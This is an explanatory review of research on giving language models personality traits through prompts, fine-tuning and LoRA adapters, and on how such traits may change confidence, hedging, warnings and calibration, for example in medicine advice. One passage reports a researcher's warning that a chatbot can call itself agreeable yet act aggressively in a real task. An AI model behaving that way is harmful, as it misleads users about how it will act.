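# Personality traits in language models and their effect on confidence, hedging and warnings

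## What it means to give a language model a personality trait

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers and researchers can change how a model answers, and many of them describe the change in terms of human personality, such as making the model more agreeable or more neurotic. A trait, in this usage, is a tendency that shows across many situations. For a model, the word describes a pattern in the outputs and implies nothing about inner experience. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), a study that gives models personality questionnaires, likewise uses "personality" only as a name for patterns in the answers.

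People act on how sure an answer sounds. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take paracetamol with a cold remedy, and the developer has instructed the model to answer as a highly neurotic person. The reply may be full of doubts. Those doubts could be useful, since many cold remedies already contain paracetamol and taking both can exceed the safe dose. But if the model expresses the same doubts in every reply, the user learns nothing from them about whether this combination is safe.

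### How a chat model gets its default manner

Developers build a chat model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. People of every temperament wrote that text, so the resulting base model can continue a passage in many voices. During post-training, developers train the model on example conversations and human preferences. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use its predictions to train the chat model toward answers that score well. Some developers also train it to follow a written specification of good conduct. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe the result as one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant", which the model plays unless something shifts it to another.

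A model therefore has a manner before anyone assigns it a trait. Lu and colleagues instructed three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, and looked for the main line along which the characters differed. In all three models that line ran from fantastical figures to sober professionals, and the default Assistant lay almost at the professional extreme. When they repeated the exercise with 240 traits, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" fell at the Assistant's end, and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the opposite end. Gemma's default was closest to calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic. An instruction to be neurotic thus has to move the model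 away from a fairly calm default, and how far probably differs from model to model.

Questionnaire results support the same conclusion. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the same personality questionnaire to six base models and to the post-trained version of each. The post-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and on most traits their answers varied less from one run to the next. All twelve were small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from families such as LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5, so the comparison doesn't show how much post-training shifts the scores of the much larger systems of 2026.

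There are three common ways to move a model off its default:

- A trait prompt is text placed before the task that tells the model to answer as someone high or low on a trait.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, such as dialogues in an anxious voice, which changes the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its output).
- Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it writes, to strengthen or weaken the trait.

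*Personality Latents* (2026) points out that methods based on trait labels are only as fine-grained as the labels. For example, they can give a model "high neuroticism" in general, but not the specific way a particular person is anxious.

A trait prompt may explicitly request doubt or confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that describes the model as a person with very high neuroticism who often feels anxious and tense. It also includes instructions to "mention your fears or doubts" and to make self-critical or pessimistic remarks. Their prompt for low neuroticism includes an instruction to "convey confidence". Given the high-neuroticism prompt, the model would very likely express doubts in its reply about paracetamol, but this would show only that it can follow instructions. Evidence of a tendency has to come from behaviour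 the prompt didn't request, such as recommending a pharmacist or giving a lower number when someone asks how sure it is.

### The Big Five and how questionnaires score them

Most studies of model personality take their traits from the Big Five, the standard description of human personality along five dimensions. Openness is curiosity about new ideas and experiences. Conscientiousness is diligence and orderliness. Extraversion is sociability and a tendency to be cheerful. Agreeableness covers trust, sympathy and cooperation. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel distress and other negative emotions. People can fall anywhere along each dimension, but experiments on models usually compare only the two ends.

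A questionnaire turns these descriptions into numbers. He and Lei (2025), in *Differential pathways from personality to risk-taking*, gave a common one, the Big Five Inventory-2, to 110 university students in Chengdu, China. The inventory has 60 short statements, twelve for each trait, and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, so the total for a trait lies between 12 and 60. The students averaged about 39 on neuroticism, which this questionnaire calls "negative emotionality".

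Researchers can put the same statements to a model to get its self-report score. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) presented each statement in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted answers, "1" to "5", and took the most likely one, rather than having the model write a reply. Since one model with one prompt yields a single set of answers, too little for statistics, they repeated the test 1,250 times with different instructions and short invented biographies.

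Such a score is meaningful only if the test is reliable and valid. On a reliable test, statements about the same trait should draw similar answers, and a person who retakes the test some weeks later should score about the same. Psychologists express both kinds of consistency as coefficients, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the Big Five Inventory-2, He and Lei cite values of 0.88 to 0.90 for consistency between statements and 0.76 to 0.84 for consistency between sittings. Validity is a harder requirement, which is that the test measures the trait it claims to measure. To check it, Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether a trait score agrees with the score for the same trait on another questionnaire, stays distinct from scores for other traits, and relates to outside measures as it does in people.

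A test can be reliable without being valid. A model could agree with every anxious statement every time it is tested and still answer the paracetamol question with a flat "yes, that's fine". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise two further doubts about the usual practice in *BIG5-CHAT*. Some statements, such as those about being the life of the party, make no sense for a language model, which does not attend parties. Many researchers also write their trait prompts from the same questionnaires they later use to test the model, so a high score shows little more than that the model has repeated what the prompt contained.

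### Self-description, style and choices

Much confusion in this field arises because studies use the word "personality" for different things. Some use it to mean how a model describes itself. For example, a neurotic chatbot will probably rate the statement "I worry a lot" 5 out of 5.

Others mean a style of writing. Li and colleagues summarise earlier research finding that neuroticism shows in people's language as frequent words for negative emotion, extraversion as social and cheerful words, agreeableness as affectionate and communal ones, openness as intellectual vocabulary, and conscientiousness as talk of achievement. By this standard, the chatbot is neurotic if its reply about paracetamol repeatedly uses words like "afraid" and "worried", even if its advice is the same as the default model's.

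The remaining use concerns the choices a model makes in tasks, such as whether a chatbot tells the user to go ahead, first asks which cold remedy it is, or drops its answer when the user objects. Han and colleagues adapted tests of this kind from psychology. In one, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some earn points and others carry a penalty. Another tests whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when it sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. They found that a model's self-report score was a poor guide to what it did in such tasks.

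Expressions of doubt are awkward to study because they can be a matter of style or of choice. For example, "I'm terribly anxious about this, but it's fine" changes only the tone of an answer, while "Don't take both until you have read the label" changes what the user does next.

### Hedges, warnings and calibration

A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". A warning is a statement about risk, limits or the need for expert advice, added to an answer. "It is probably safe" contains only a hedge, and "Too much paracetamol damages the liver, so check the label" contains only a warning. Instructing a model to be neurotic might increase either one without changing the other, and a study that counts them together would not detect this.

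Stated confidence is the probability or rating a model gives when asked how sure it is of an answer. Chen and colleagues used the usual procedure to measure it. They first had the model judge how well a passage answered a search query. They then sent a second prompt that repeated the trait instruction and the model's judgment, and asked for a number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute confidence). The model gives this number in a separate step from its answer, and the two need not match. For example, a model can use "perhaps" throughout a reply and still rate its confidence at 95.

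Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers about medicines, about ninety of them should be right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident, and if more are right, it is underconfident. He and Lei measured calibration in their students by asking them to give a range for each of ten facts, such as Mozart's year of birth, wide enough that they felt 90% sure it contained the true value. Well-calibrated students would have missed about one fact in ten, but these students missed six on average.

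A chatbot's doubt helps users spot wrong answers only if its confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones. Researchers call this property discrimination, and good calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of medicine questions correctly but states 90% confidence in every answer. If an instruction to be neurotic lowered every rating to 70%, the chatbot would be perfectly calibrated, but users would be no better able to tell which answers were wrong.

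### What findings on people lead one to expect

Research on people gives a first idea of what to expect from models. According to Chen and colleagues, extraverts tend to be more confident and more prone to overconfidence, while people high in neuroticism are less confident and often underrate their own performance, though the link varies with the task and the subject. Among the students in Chengdu, overconfidence rose with extraversion (a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and fell with neuroticism (−0.38). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 14% of the differences in overconfidence between students.

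In *The problem with confidence*, Douglas, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) call the evidence on traits and confidence mixed, and note that confidence ratings shift with the nature and difficulty of the questions. In their own sample of 220 employed adults, underconfident and overconfident people both showed less social confidence and more inner conflict than the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a single scale running from anxious, underconfident people to extraverted, overconfident ones. Studies disagree partly because psychologists have used "overconfidence" inconsistently, as Moore and Healy found. One sense is overestimating a result, as when a student expects five right answers on a quiz and gets three. He and Lei measured another, excessive certainty about particular facts.

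The idea that people differ in their general level of confidence has better support. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* cites work in which confidence ratings from five intelligence tests formed a factor separate from accuracy. In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a joint study by two research teams that disagreed on the question, 942 American adults did tasks in which success was apparently a matter of chance. Those who expected to do well on one task tended to expect to do well on the others. The study concludes only that overconfidence "might be a trait".

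*Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* is the human study that bears most directly on the anxious chatbot. In its second experiment, 473 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and which of two countries had more inhabitants, and rated their confidence each time. People who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the other (a correlation of 0.52). Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression gave lower ratings, although in the first experiment, with 344 people, their answers on the dots were no less accurate. None of the Big Five traits predicted confidence once the analysis included these symptoms. Neuroticism may still matter, because it overlaps heavily with anxiety and their effects are hard to separate when both are in the analysis. More importantly, anxious people were no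 better than others, relative to their accuracy, at being less sure when they were wrong, and no Big Five trait made a difference either.

If models followed the human pattern, an instruction to be neurotic would lower stated confidence across the board, and there would be little reason to expect the drop to be concentrated on wrong answers. But the analogy is loose, because a developer assigns the model its trait, while the people tested already had theirs. The model has also learned from a vast body of writing in which nervous characters doubt themselves. It may link anxiety with doubt because writers so often do, and the link may be stronger in the model than in real anxious people.

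## What questionnaires show about traits set by prompts

Before measuring how neuroticism affects a chatbot's confidence, researchers must check that the instruction to be neurotic has taken effect. They usually do this with a questionnaire, placing a trait prompt before each statement, collecting the model's ratings, and seeing whether the score moves in the intended direction. In large models it nearly always does. But trait prompts often contain much the same words as the questionnaire, so the meaning of the result depends on the prompt's wording.

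### Three ways to write a trait prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues build their prompts from adjectives. They started with 70 pairs of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had found to mark the Big Five when people rate one another. They matched these pairs to the five traits and to the 30 narrower facets that their questionnaire measures. Where a facet had too few adjectives, a specialist in test design wrote more, bringing the total to 104 pairs. For example, anxiety, a facet of neuroticism, runs from "easygoing" to "anxious". The qualifiers "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set the strength. With the plain adjective, they give four levels on each side of a neutral midpoint, or nine in all.

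A prompt for the highest level of neuroticism, with a test statement attached, would look roughly like this invented example:

> For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: "I like to remodel homes. I'm extremely anxious and extremely emotionally unstable." How accurately does the statement "I worry about things" describe you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate)?

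Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, have the model write most of the prompt itself, a method they call Personality Prompting. They begin with a bare label, "You are a neurotic person". They then replace the label with keywords from psychological research, such as "anxious", "tense" and "worrying", and ask the model to describe in a few sentences what people with these qualities are like. The resulting portrait goes in front of the test question. For the low end of a trait, they use opposites of the keywords that the model supplies. A portrait of a neurotic person might read:

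> You worry about small things long after others have forgotten them. When a friend is slow to reply, you grow tense and go over your last conversation to find what you did wrong.

A newer method, described by Cho and Cheong (2025) in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, sets each trait with a one-sentence description and a numerical score. For neuroticism, the prompt describes high scorers as "more emotionally reactive and prone to mood swings" and then adds a line such as "Your neuroticism score is 80 out of 100". After covering all five traits, it instructs the model to respond with this personality. A longer version gives a description and a score for each of 30 facets. One line in that version mentions people who "frequently lose confidence in themselves", so a researcher who used it to study stated confidence would partly be prompting the model for the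 result.

### How far the scores move

Serapio-García and colleagues tested their method on twelve models trained to follow instructions. They combined each of 45 descriptions (five traits at nine levels each) with 50 short biographies, which made 2,250 prompts per model. The model rated 300 statements with each prompt. In eleven of the twelve models, the trait levels set in the prompts and those measured by the questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.80 or more.

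A correlation shows only that the scores rise in the right order. A model whose score rose from 3.0 to 3.3 in nine even steps would have a perfect correlation. The researchers therefore also compared the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, where the largest possible gap is 4 points. The gap averaged 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model, and was at least 3 for GPT-4o and the other largest models. For the smallest models it was generally no more than about 2, and for Mistral 7B Instruct it was only 0.78.

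The wording of the prompt alone could account for some of a shift that small. In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024), Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues gave three models a questionnaire without any trait prompt, then repeated it with the added sentence "Answer as if you were a person". The sentence names no trait, yet at one setting it raised Llama 2's extraversion score from 3.33 to 3.58. A shift of 3 points is far larger than wording effects of this kind.

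Setting all five traits at once was harder. Serapio-García and colleagues tried every combination of extremely high and extremely low levels. Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by at least 2.5 points per trait on average, but the range of scores for smaller models shrank considerably. In Flan-PaLM 8B, for example, the gap between low and high agreeableness fell from 1.75 points to 0.64.

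These figures come from the preprint, which first appeared in 2023. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, repeats the main findings: 18 models tested, nine levels per trait, and more dependable results from larger models trained to follow instructions. The newest model in the preprint's tests is GPT-4o, from 2024, so the figures are out of date in 2026. The pattern across model sizes suggests that current systems would follow such prompts at least as closely, but this is an extrapolation.

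Cho and Cheong extended the work to somewhat newer but small models: Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 14B and a Mistral model that they list at 25 billion parameters. They raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, held the other four at 50, and gave the model two questionnaires. Most correlations between assigned and measured scores exceeded 0.85. The failures were in Llama 3. Its openness score on one questionnaire fell slightly as the assigned value rose (a correlation of −0.24), and its conscientiousness score with a different version of the prompt was almost unrelated to the assigned value (0.03).

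The exact level of a trait is much harder to set than its direction. When Cho and Cheong gave each simulated person random scores on all five traits, the measured scores typically missed the assigned ones by 21 points out of 100 in the best case, Phi-4 with the short prompt and a scale of 0 to 10. Llama 3 missed by 30 to 33. If the random scores were spread evenly over the scale, Llama 3 did no better than a model that scored in the middle on every trait, which would miss by about 29 to 32 points. Cho and Cheong also tried to copy 17 graduate students by putting their questionnaire scores into prompts. The typical error was about 1.8, compared with roughly 2.0 for random scores. "Neuroticism 80 out of 100" is therefore best read as "rather neurotic", and small differences between assigned numbers probably mean little.

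### Neuroticism is the hardest trait to set

Of the five traits, neuroticism matters most for hedging and doubt, and in the older models it was the least responsive to prompts. Jiang and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-3.5. Naming conscientiousness in the prompt was enough to bring the model's score for that trait to 4.96 out of 5, but naming neuroticism lowered its neuroticism score. Only the descriptive portrait raised it, by less than two thirds of a point. When Cho and Cheong repeated Personality Prompting on Alpaca 7B, a small model that Jiang and colleagues had also tested, the neuroticism score fell.

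| Study | Model | Prompt for high neuroticism | Score without prompt | Score with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Bare label | 3.12 | 2.83 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Portrait | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Alpaca 7B | Portrait | 2.75 | 3.46 |
| Cho and Cheong | Alpaca 7B | Portrait | 3.01 | 2.67 |
| Cho and Cheong | Alpaca 7B | Score of 100 out of 100, short version | 3.01 | 2.73 |

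The disagreement over Alpaca goes beyond neuroticism. In the original study the portraits raised all five traits, but in the repeat they raised only agreeableness. The two teams' questionnaires had 120 and 1,000 statements, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe Alpaca as insensitive to trait prompts, so it may be a poor model for testing them.

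Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training causes the problem, because developers discourage models from expressing anxiety or anger. That could well be true of commercial chatbots, but it fits Alpaca less well, since its makers trained an existing model on 52,000 examples of following instructions rather than training it to be calm. The problem also seems smaller in later models. In Cho and Cheong's tests of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-4, the correlation for neuroticism was at least 0.83 with every prompt and both questionnaires. Anyone studying an anxious chatbot still needs to check that the prompt raises neuroticism with the particular model and wording, because a prompt meant to raise it can lower it.

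### What a high score can mean

Li and colleagues objected to trait prompts written from the test questionnaire. Their objection still applies when the prompt and the questionnaire only share vocabulary, because a model that has learned how "anxious" and "worry" go together can give the expected answer regardless of its other behavior.

In these studies, the prompts overlapped with the tests by design. Serapio-García and colleagues chose adjectives to cover the facets of the questionnaire they used as the test. Cho and Cheong based their longer prompt on the facets of a well-known inventory, and one of their two tests measures the same facets. Jiang and colleagues avoided some of the overlap by having the model write the portraits in its own words, but it wrote them from keywords that mean nearly the same as the test statements.

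Shared words cannot explain everything, since Mistral 7B Instruct was given the same adjectives as the larger models and its scores barely changed. Differences in comprehension are a more likely explanation. Serapio-García and colleagues observe that models with better results on reading and reasoning tests also had more reliable and valid personality scores, and they suspect that the same abilities explain both. If they are right, a high anxiety score shows that a capable model can work out which answers an extremely anxious person would choose. This ability differs from a tendency to be anxious in other situations.

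*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* treats setting a model's personality as a control problem. On this view, the questionnaire serves as a manipulation check, which tests whether a treatment worked before anyone measures its effects. If a model doesn't describe itself as anxious even when instructed to, there is little point in testing how anxiety affects its hedging, while a high score means only that the experiment can go ahead.

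### Whether human questionnaires suit models

A more basic objection is that the tests may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) divides this objection into three questions: whether Big Five questionnaires describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether the answers reflect internal factors like those in people.

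Questionnaires for people include reversed statements. Agreeing with "You feel comfortable around people" raises the extraversion score, and agreeing with "You let things proceed at your own pace" lowers it. Someone who ticks "very accurate" throughout scores near the middle, because the answers count as 5 on some statements and 1 on others. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in BART, an early language model. Its average for openness was 3.00, which on its own would suggest a moderately open personality, but the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 2.00, the largest possible.

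One paper concludes that GPT-3.5 and Alpaca answer as consistently as people do. Its figures support this for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5, whose answers within a trait had a spread of 1.22 to 1.76, compared with about 1.0 in a sample of 619,150 people. Trait prompts usually made GPT-3.5's answers more uniform. When the prompt described an agreeable person, it gave the highest score on every agreeableness statement. The prompt describing a neurotic person also worked, but the spread was still 1.42, with GPT-3.5 describing itself as neurotic on some statements and calm on others.

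The other difficulty is that a prompt for one trait can change others, as happened in GPT-3.5. The extraverted portrait lowered neuroticism from 3.12 to 1.58, a larger change than the neurotic portrait made in raising it. The neurotic portrait lowered extraversion from 4.00 to 2.86, nearly twice as much as it raised neuroticism. This matters for studies of confidence because extraverted people tend to be more confident. If a "neurotic" GPT-3.5 had sounded less sure of its answers, the cause could have been higher neuroticism, lower extraversion, or a general shift toward describing itself less favourably.

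Serapio-García and colleagues offer some evidence for the defence. In one 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, openness stayed near 3.00 when the prompts targeted other traits, though conscientiousness and neuroticism varied more. But they also ran a validity check without trait prompts, which required scores for the same trait on two questionnaires to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, by at least 0.40 on average. According to their table, seven of the twelve instruction-trained models failed, including GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.28) and, narrowly, GPT-4o mini (0.38), while GPT-4o passed (0.48). The objection is therefore strong for small and older models but weaker for the best ones, where the five traits separate fairly well.

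### Whether the scores carry over into writing

Defenders of the questionnaires reply that the scores also track what models write. Two questionnaires may agree only because they share a fault, so Serapio-García and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with text. They had the largest model from each of four families write social media posts, using the same 2,250 prompts as before, and rated the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text. Questionnaire scores and text ratings had an average correlation of 0.67. The level of neuroticism set in the prompt correlated with the text rating at 0.72 to 0.77, depending on the model. Flan-PaLM's posts were full of words like "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" at the highest level, and words like "happy" and "relaxing" at the lowest.

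So trait prompts do affect more than questionnaire answers. The correlation doesn't show whether the questionnaire adds anything to the prompt, though. The words "extremely anxious" came before both the test and the posts, and could have separately raised the score and made the posts more anxious. A stricter test would check whether higher scores still go with more anxious writing when the prompted level is the same, whereas the published figure pools all nine levels. Serapio-García and colleagues point out that 0.67 is well above the 0.38 that an earlier study found in people, but their prompts pushed the models to both extremes of every trait, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise a correlation by itself.

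Jiang and colleagues used human readers instead. GPT-3.5 wrote short essays on what it would do in imagined situations, such as noticing a strange smell and a haze in the corridor while working late. Readers judged whether each essay showed more or less of a trait than one written without a trait prompt. Of the 50 people who judged essays from the portrait method, 68% recognised the neurotic essay as more neurotic, and 90% recognised the extraverted one. Only 45% saw the careless essay as less conscientious, no better than guessing between two options. Each figure rests on a single essay, so a different sample of the model's writing could have given quite different results.

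The results from conversations are weaker. Cho and Cheong paired simulated people with random trait scores, let them talk for 20 turns, and asked three other language models which of the two showed more of a given trait, or whether they were equal. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the judges were right 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the dialogue. Some pairs must have had similar scores, which made the task harder than telling one extreme from the other, and the judges make mistakes of their own. Even so, the differences were hard to see in conversations written by models whose questionnaire scores closely followed the assigned ones.

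These tests all look at tone or at what a model says it would do. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes the original work as mostly confined to "constrained survey-style tasks" and treats its effect on wider behaviour as an open question. Gregory Serapio-García himself warns, in the account by St John's College, Cambridge, that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively in a real task with the same prompt.

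## What training experiments show about traits set by fine-tuning

A trait prompt shows the model the trait's name, or words close to it, every time it answers. After fine-tuning, a researcher can leave those words out. For example, they can ask a model trained to be neurotic an ordinary question and see whether the answer still sounds anxious.

### How training changes a model

The simplest form of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, uses example prompts paired with the answers developers want. Training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable.

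Preference training uses two answers to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For the question about paracetamol and a cold remedy, the chosen answer might fret over the dose while the rejected one gives the same advice calmly. The method in the studies below is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each answer it computes Δ, the logarithm of the answer's probability in the model being trained minus the same logarithm in the original. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

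> −log σ( β × [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)] )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The quantity falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Since both answers address the same question, the model learns mostly from the difference between them, which is the trait if they differ in nothing else.

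Either kind of training can use a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin matrices of 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, where 64 is the adapter's rank. Together these hold only about half a million numbers. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix, so a program can add it to the original when the model runs. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

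### Training on dialogues based on human writing

Li and colleagues wanted training text that reflects how people with different traits write, rather than how questionnaires describe them. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's Big Five scores, to make five "expert" models, one for each trait. They then took 10,000 social situations from a collection of dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. For each situation, a base model wrote ten new replies, a high and a low one for each trait, which made 100,000 dialogues. To steer a reply, the program multiplied the expert's scores for the possible next words by a strength factor and added them to the base model's scores at every step.

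Models wrote every reply, so the link to real people is indirect. To check the method, the researchers had their generator complete 1,000 posts and trained a separate classifier to predict the trait level. On average, the classifier correctly identified the intended level in 80.4% of these posts, compared with 59.2% of posts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a prompt. The classifier and the expert models were trained on the same collection of posts, which probably favours the expert models.

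The fine-tuning data can teach a model hedging phrases directly. In one example, a friend says he is glad he could help and asks how the other person feels. The highly neurotic reply begins "Thanks, Sharif... I guess. I don't know", while the reply low in neuroticism thanks him and suggests coffee. If a model trained on such replies later hedges its answers about medicines, it may be repeating a habit of speech copied from the examples. A trait prompt can have a similar effect by explicitly asking for doubts.

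Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and 70B with LoRA adapters, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and concluded that training produces stronger traits than prompting. In the 70B model, the advantage was small. On the Big Five Inventory, prompting and both kinds of training all produced an average score of 5.0 out of 5 for "high" traits. For "low" traits, prompting reached 1.6, supervised fine-tuning 1.3 and DPO 1.4. In the 8B model, DPO largely failed to separate high from low neuroticism, with scores on a 120-item questionnaire of 3.8 when the target was high and 3.7 when it was low.

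The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the researchers named the trait and its level in the prompt when they tested the trained models. They were comparing prompting alone with training plus prompting. Training doesn't always outperform prompting, either. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, which compares several methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, reports that putting the trait in the prompt gave strong results with minimal loss of ability.

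### Trained traits and accuracy

Li and colleagues also tested the 70B models on questions unrelated to personality, covering social situations, mathematics, common misconceptions, everyday knowledge and general academic subjects. The original model, without any added trait, averaged 54.5 across these five areas.

| Trait | Prompting: high / low | Supervised fine-tuning: high / low | DPO: high / low |
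|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |

High neuroticism lowered the average score with all three methods, and high conscientiousness raised it. The results for the other traits depended on the method. Li and colleagues note that the overall pattern resembles findings on people, in whom anxiety interferes with thinking and diligence helps. But the effect of neuroticism ranged from 2.5 points with supervised fine-tuning to 20.6 with DPO, so its size can't be due to the trait alone. In mathematics, the DPO model trained for high neuroticism scored 22.1, while the one trained for low neuroticism scored 62.5.

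These losses complicate any study of confidence. If a model fine-tuned to be neurotic gets more answers wrong, its confidence should also be lower, so a drop in stated confidence might leave its calibration unchanged or even improve it. Researchers therefore have to measure the fine-tuned model's accuracy rather than reuse the original model's.

Every model in the table with supervised fine-tuning beat the original's 54.5, including the one trained to be careless. Most of the gain came from everyday knowledge, where the original scored 53.7 and the trained models scored between 73.2 and 80.1. Training on the dialogues apparently changed something besides the trait, perhaps how the model handled the question format. Comparing the high and low versions of a trait is still reasonably safe because both had similar training, but comparing either with the original mixes the effect of the trait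 with the effect of the training itself. A model trained the same way on neutral dialogues would separate the two effects, but the main comparisons don't include one.

### Ten adapters from written definitions

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They made ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the Big Five traits, and trained a neutral model for comparison.

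Each adapter starts from a short first-person definition, which the researchers call a constitution. It describes an assistant that is like people at one end of the trait, unlike those at the other end, and unremarkable on the remaining four traits. For each training question, another language model, GLM-4.5-Air, acts as the teacher and writes one answer that fits the definition and one that goes against it. The researchers then train the adapter on these pairs using DPO.

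In an earlier version, Llama itself wrote the rejected answer and the teacher wrote the preferred one. The answers could then differ in general style as well as in the trait, so the adapter could learn to imitate the teacher's style. When the teacher wrote both answers, there was less spillover between traits, and amplifiers and suppressors had opposite effects.

In the next stage, self-reflection, the model writes about its own character and talks with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on these texts strengthens the trait. The finished adapter therefore affects how the model describes itself as well as how it answers, so a high questionnaire score afterwards is partly a result of training the model on self-descriptions.

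The researchers measured the result with TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models, and with a language model that judged the traits visible in written answers. They had calibrated this judge against a panel validated by people. Each of the ten adapters moved its own trait in the intended direction, and by more than any other trait, but each also moved at least one other trait. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness fell little, and often not at all.

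Five other models (Qwen3 8B and 32B, and Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B) went through the same training. Most of the evidence on them comes from the TRAIT test and one test of general knowledge, so it covers how the models describe themselves more than how they behave. Training with a different teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced essentially the same behaviour, and the trait remained strong when the researchers cut the rank of the finished adapters from 64 to as low as 1. The adapters also worked on a blend of weights only a quarter of the way from the base model to the post-trained one. Results were mixed on a model trained only on text written before 1930, even though the researchers had rewritten the definitions in the language of the period.

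The informal project wiki page *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* describes a partial repeat with ten new adapters, trained without the self-reflection stage. It reports that all ten moved their trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. This is encouraging, but the record is unreviewed and the repeat reuses the original definitions. The larger question is whether the method works as well on the much bigger commercial systems of 2026, since the largest model Baines and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters.

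### Scaling, inverting and adding adapters

An adapter is a set of numbers added to the model's weights, so a researcher can do arithmetic with it. Let W stand for the original weights and N for the changes in the neuroticism amplifier. The weights of the altered model are then:

> W + s × N

Setting s to 1 applies the adapter as trained, 0.5 applies half the change, and −1 applies the opposite change, which should make the model calmer. Adding two adapters, for example one for neuroticism and one for openness (O), gives W + s × N + t × O, where s and t set their strengths separately. *Personality Vector* (2025) had already used the same idea with whole models. It subtracts the original weights from those of a fine-tuned model, multiplies the difference by a chosen factor, and adds the result to another model.

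In the tests by Baines and colleagues, the target trait rose fairly steadily with the adapter's scale, and two adapters together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. Inverting an adapter that amplifies a trait worked much like applying the one that suppresses it. When they combined the adapter that lowers conscientiousness with the one that raises extraversion, Llama's score on each of those traits was close to its score with that trait's adapter alone. The effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

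The judge's scale limits some of these comparisons. It runs from −4 to 4, and unaltered Llama scored 2 on openness, so an amplifier could raise that score by at most 2 points, while a suppressor could lower it by up to 6. A larger shift from the suppressor would not by itself mean that openness is easier to remove than to add.

Large scales also reduce accuracy. The researchers gave Llama five adapters at once, one for each trait, at random scales. When the scales added up to no more than about 2, for example 0.4 for each adapter, the model mostly kept its general knowledge. Above that, losses became much more likely, though they varied with the particular adapters. Larger models lost far less. In an experiment on confidence, turning up neuroticism until the effect is obvious risks also making a small model wrong more often.

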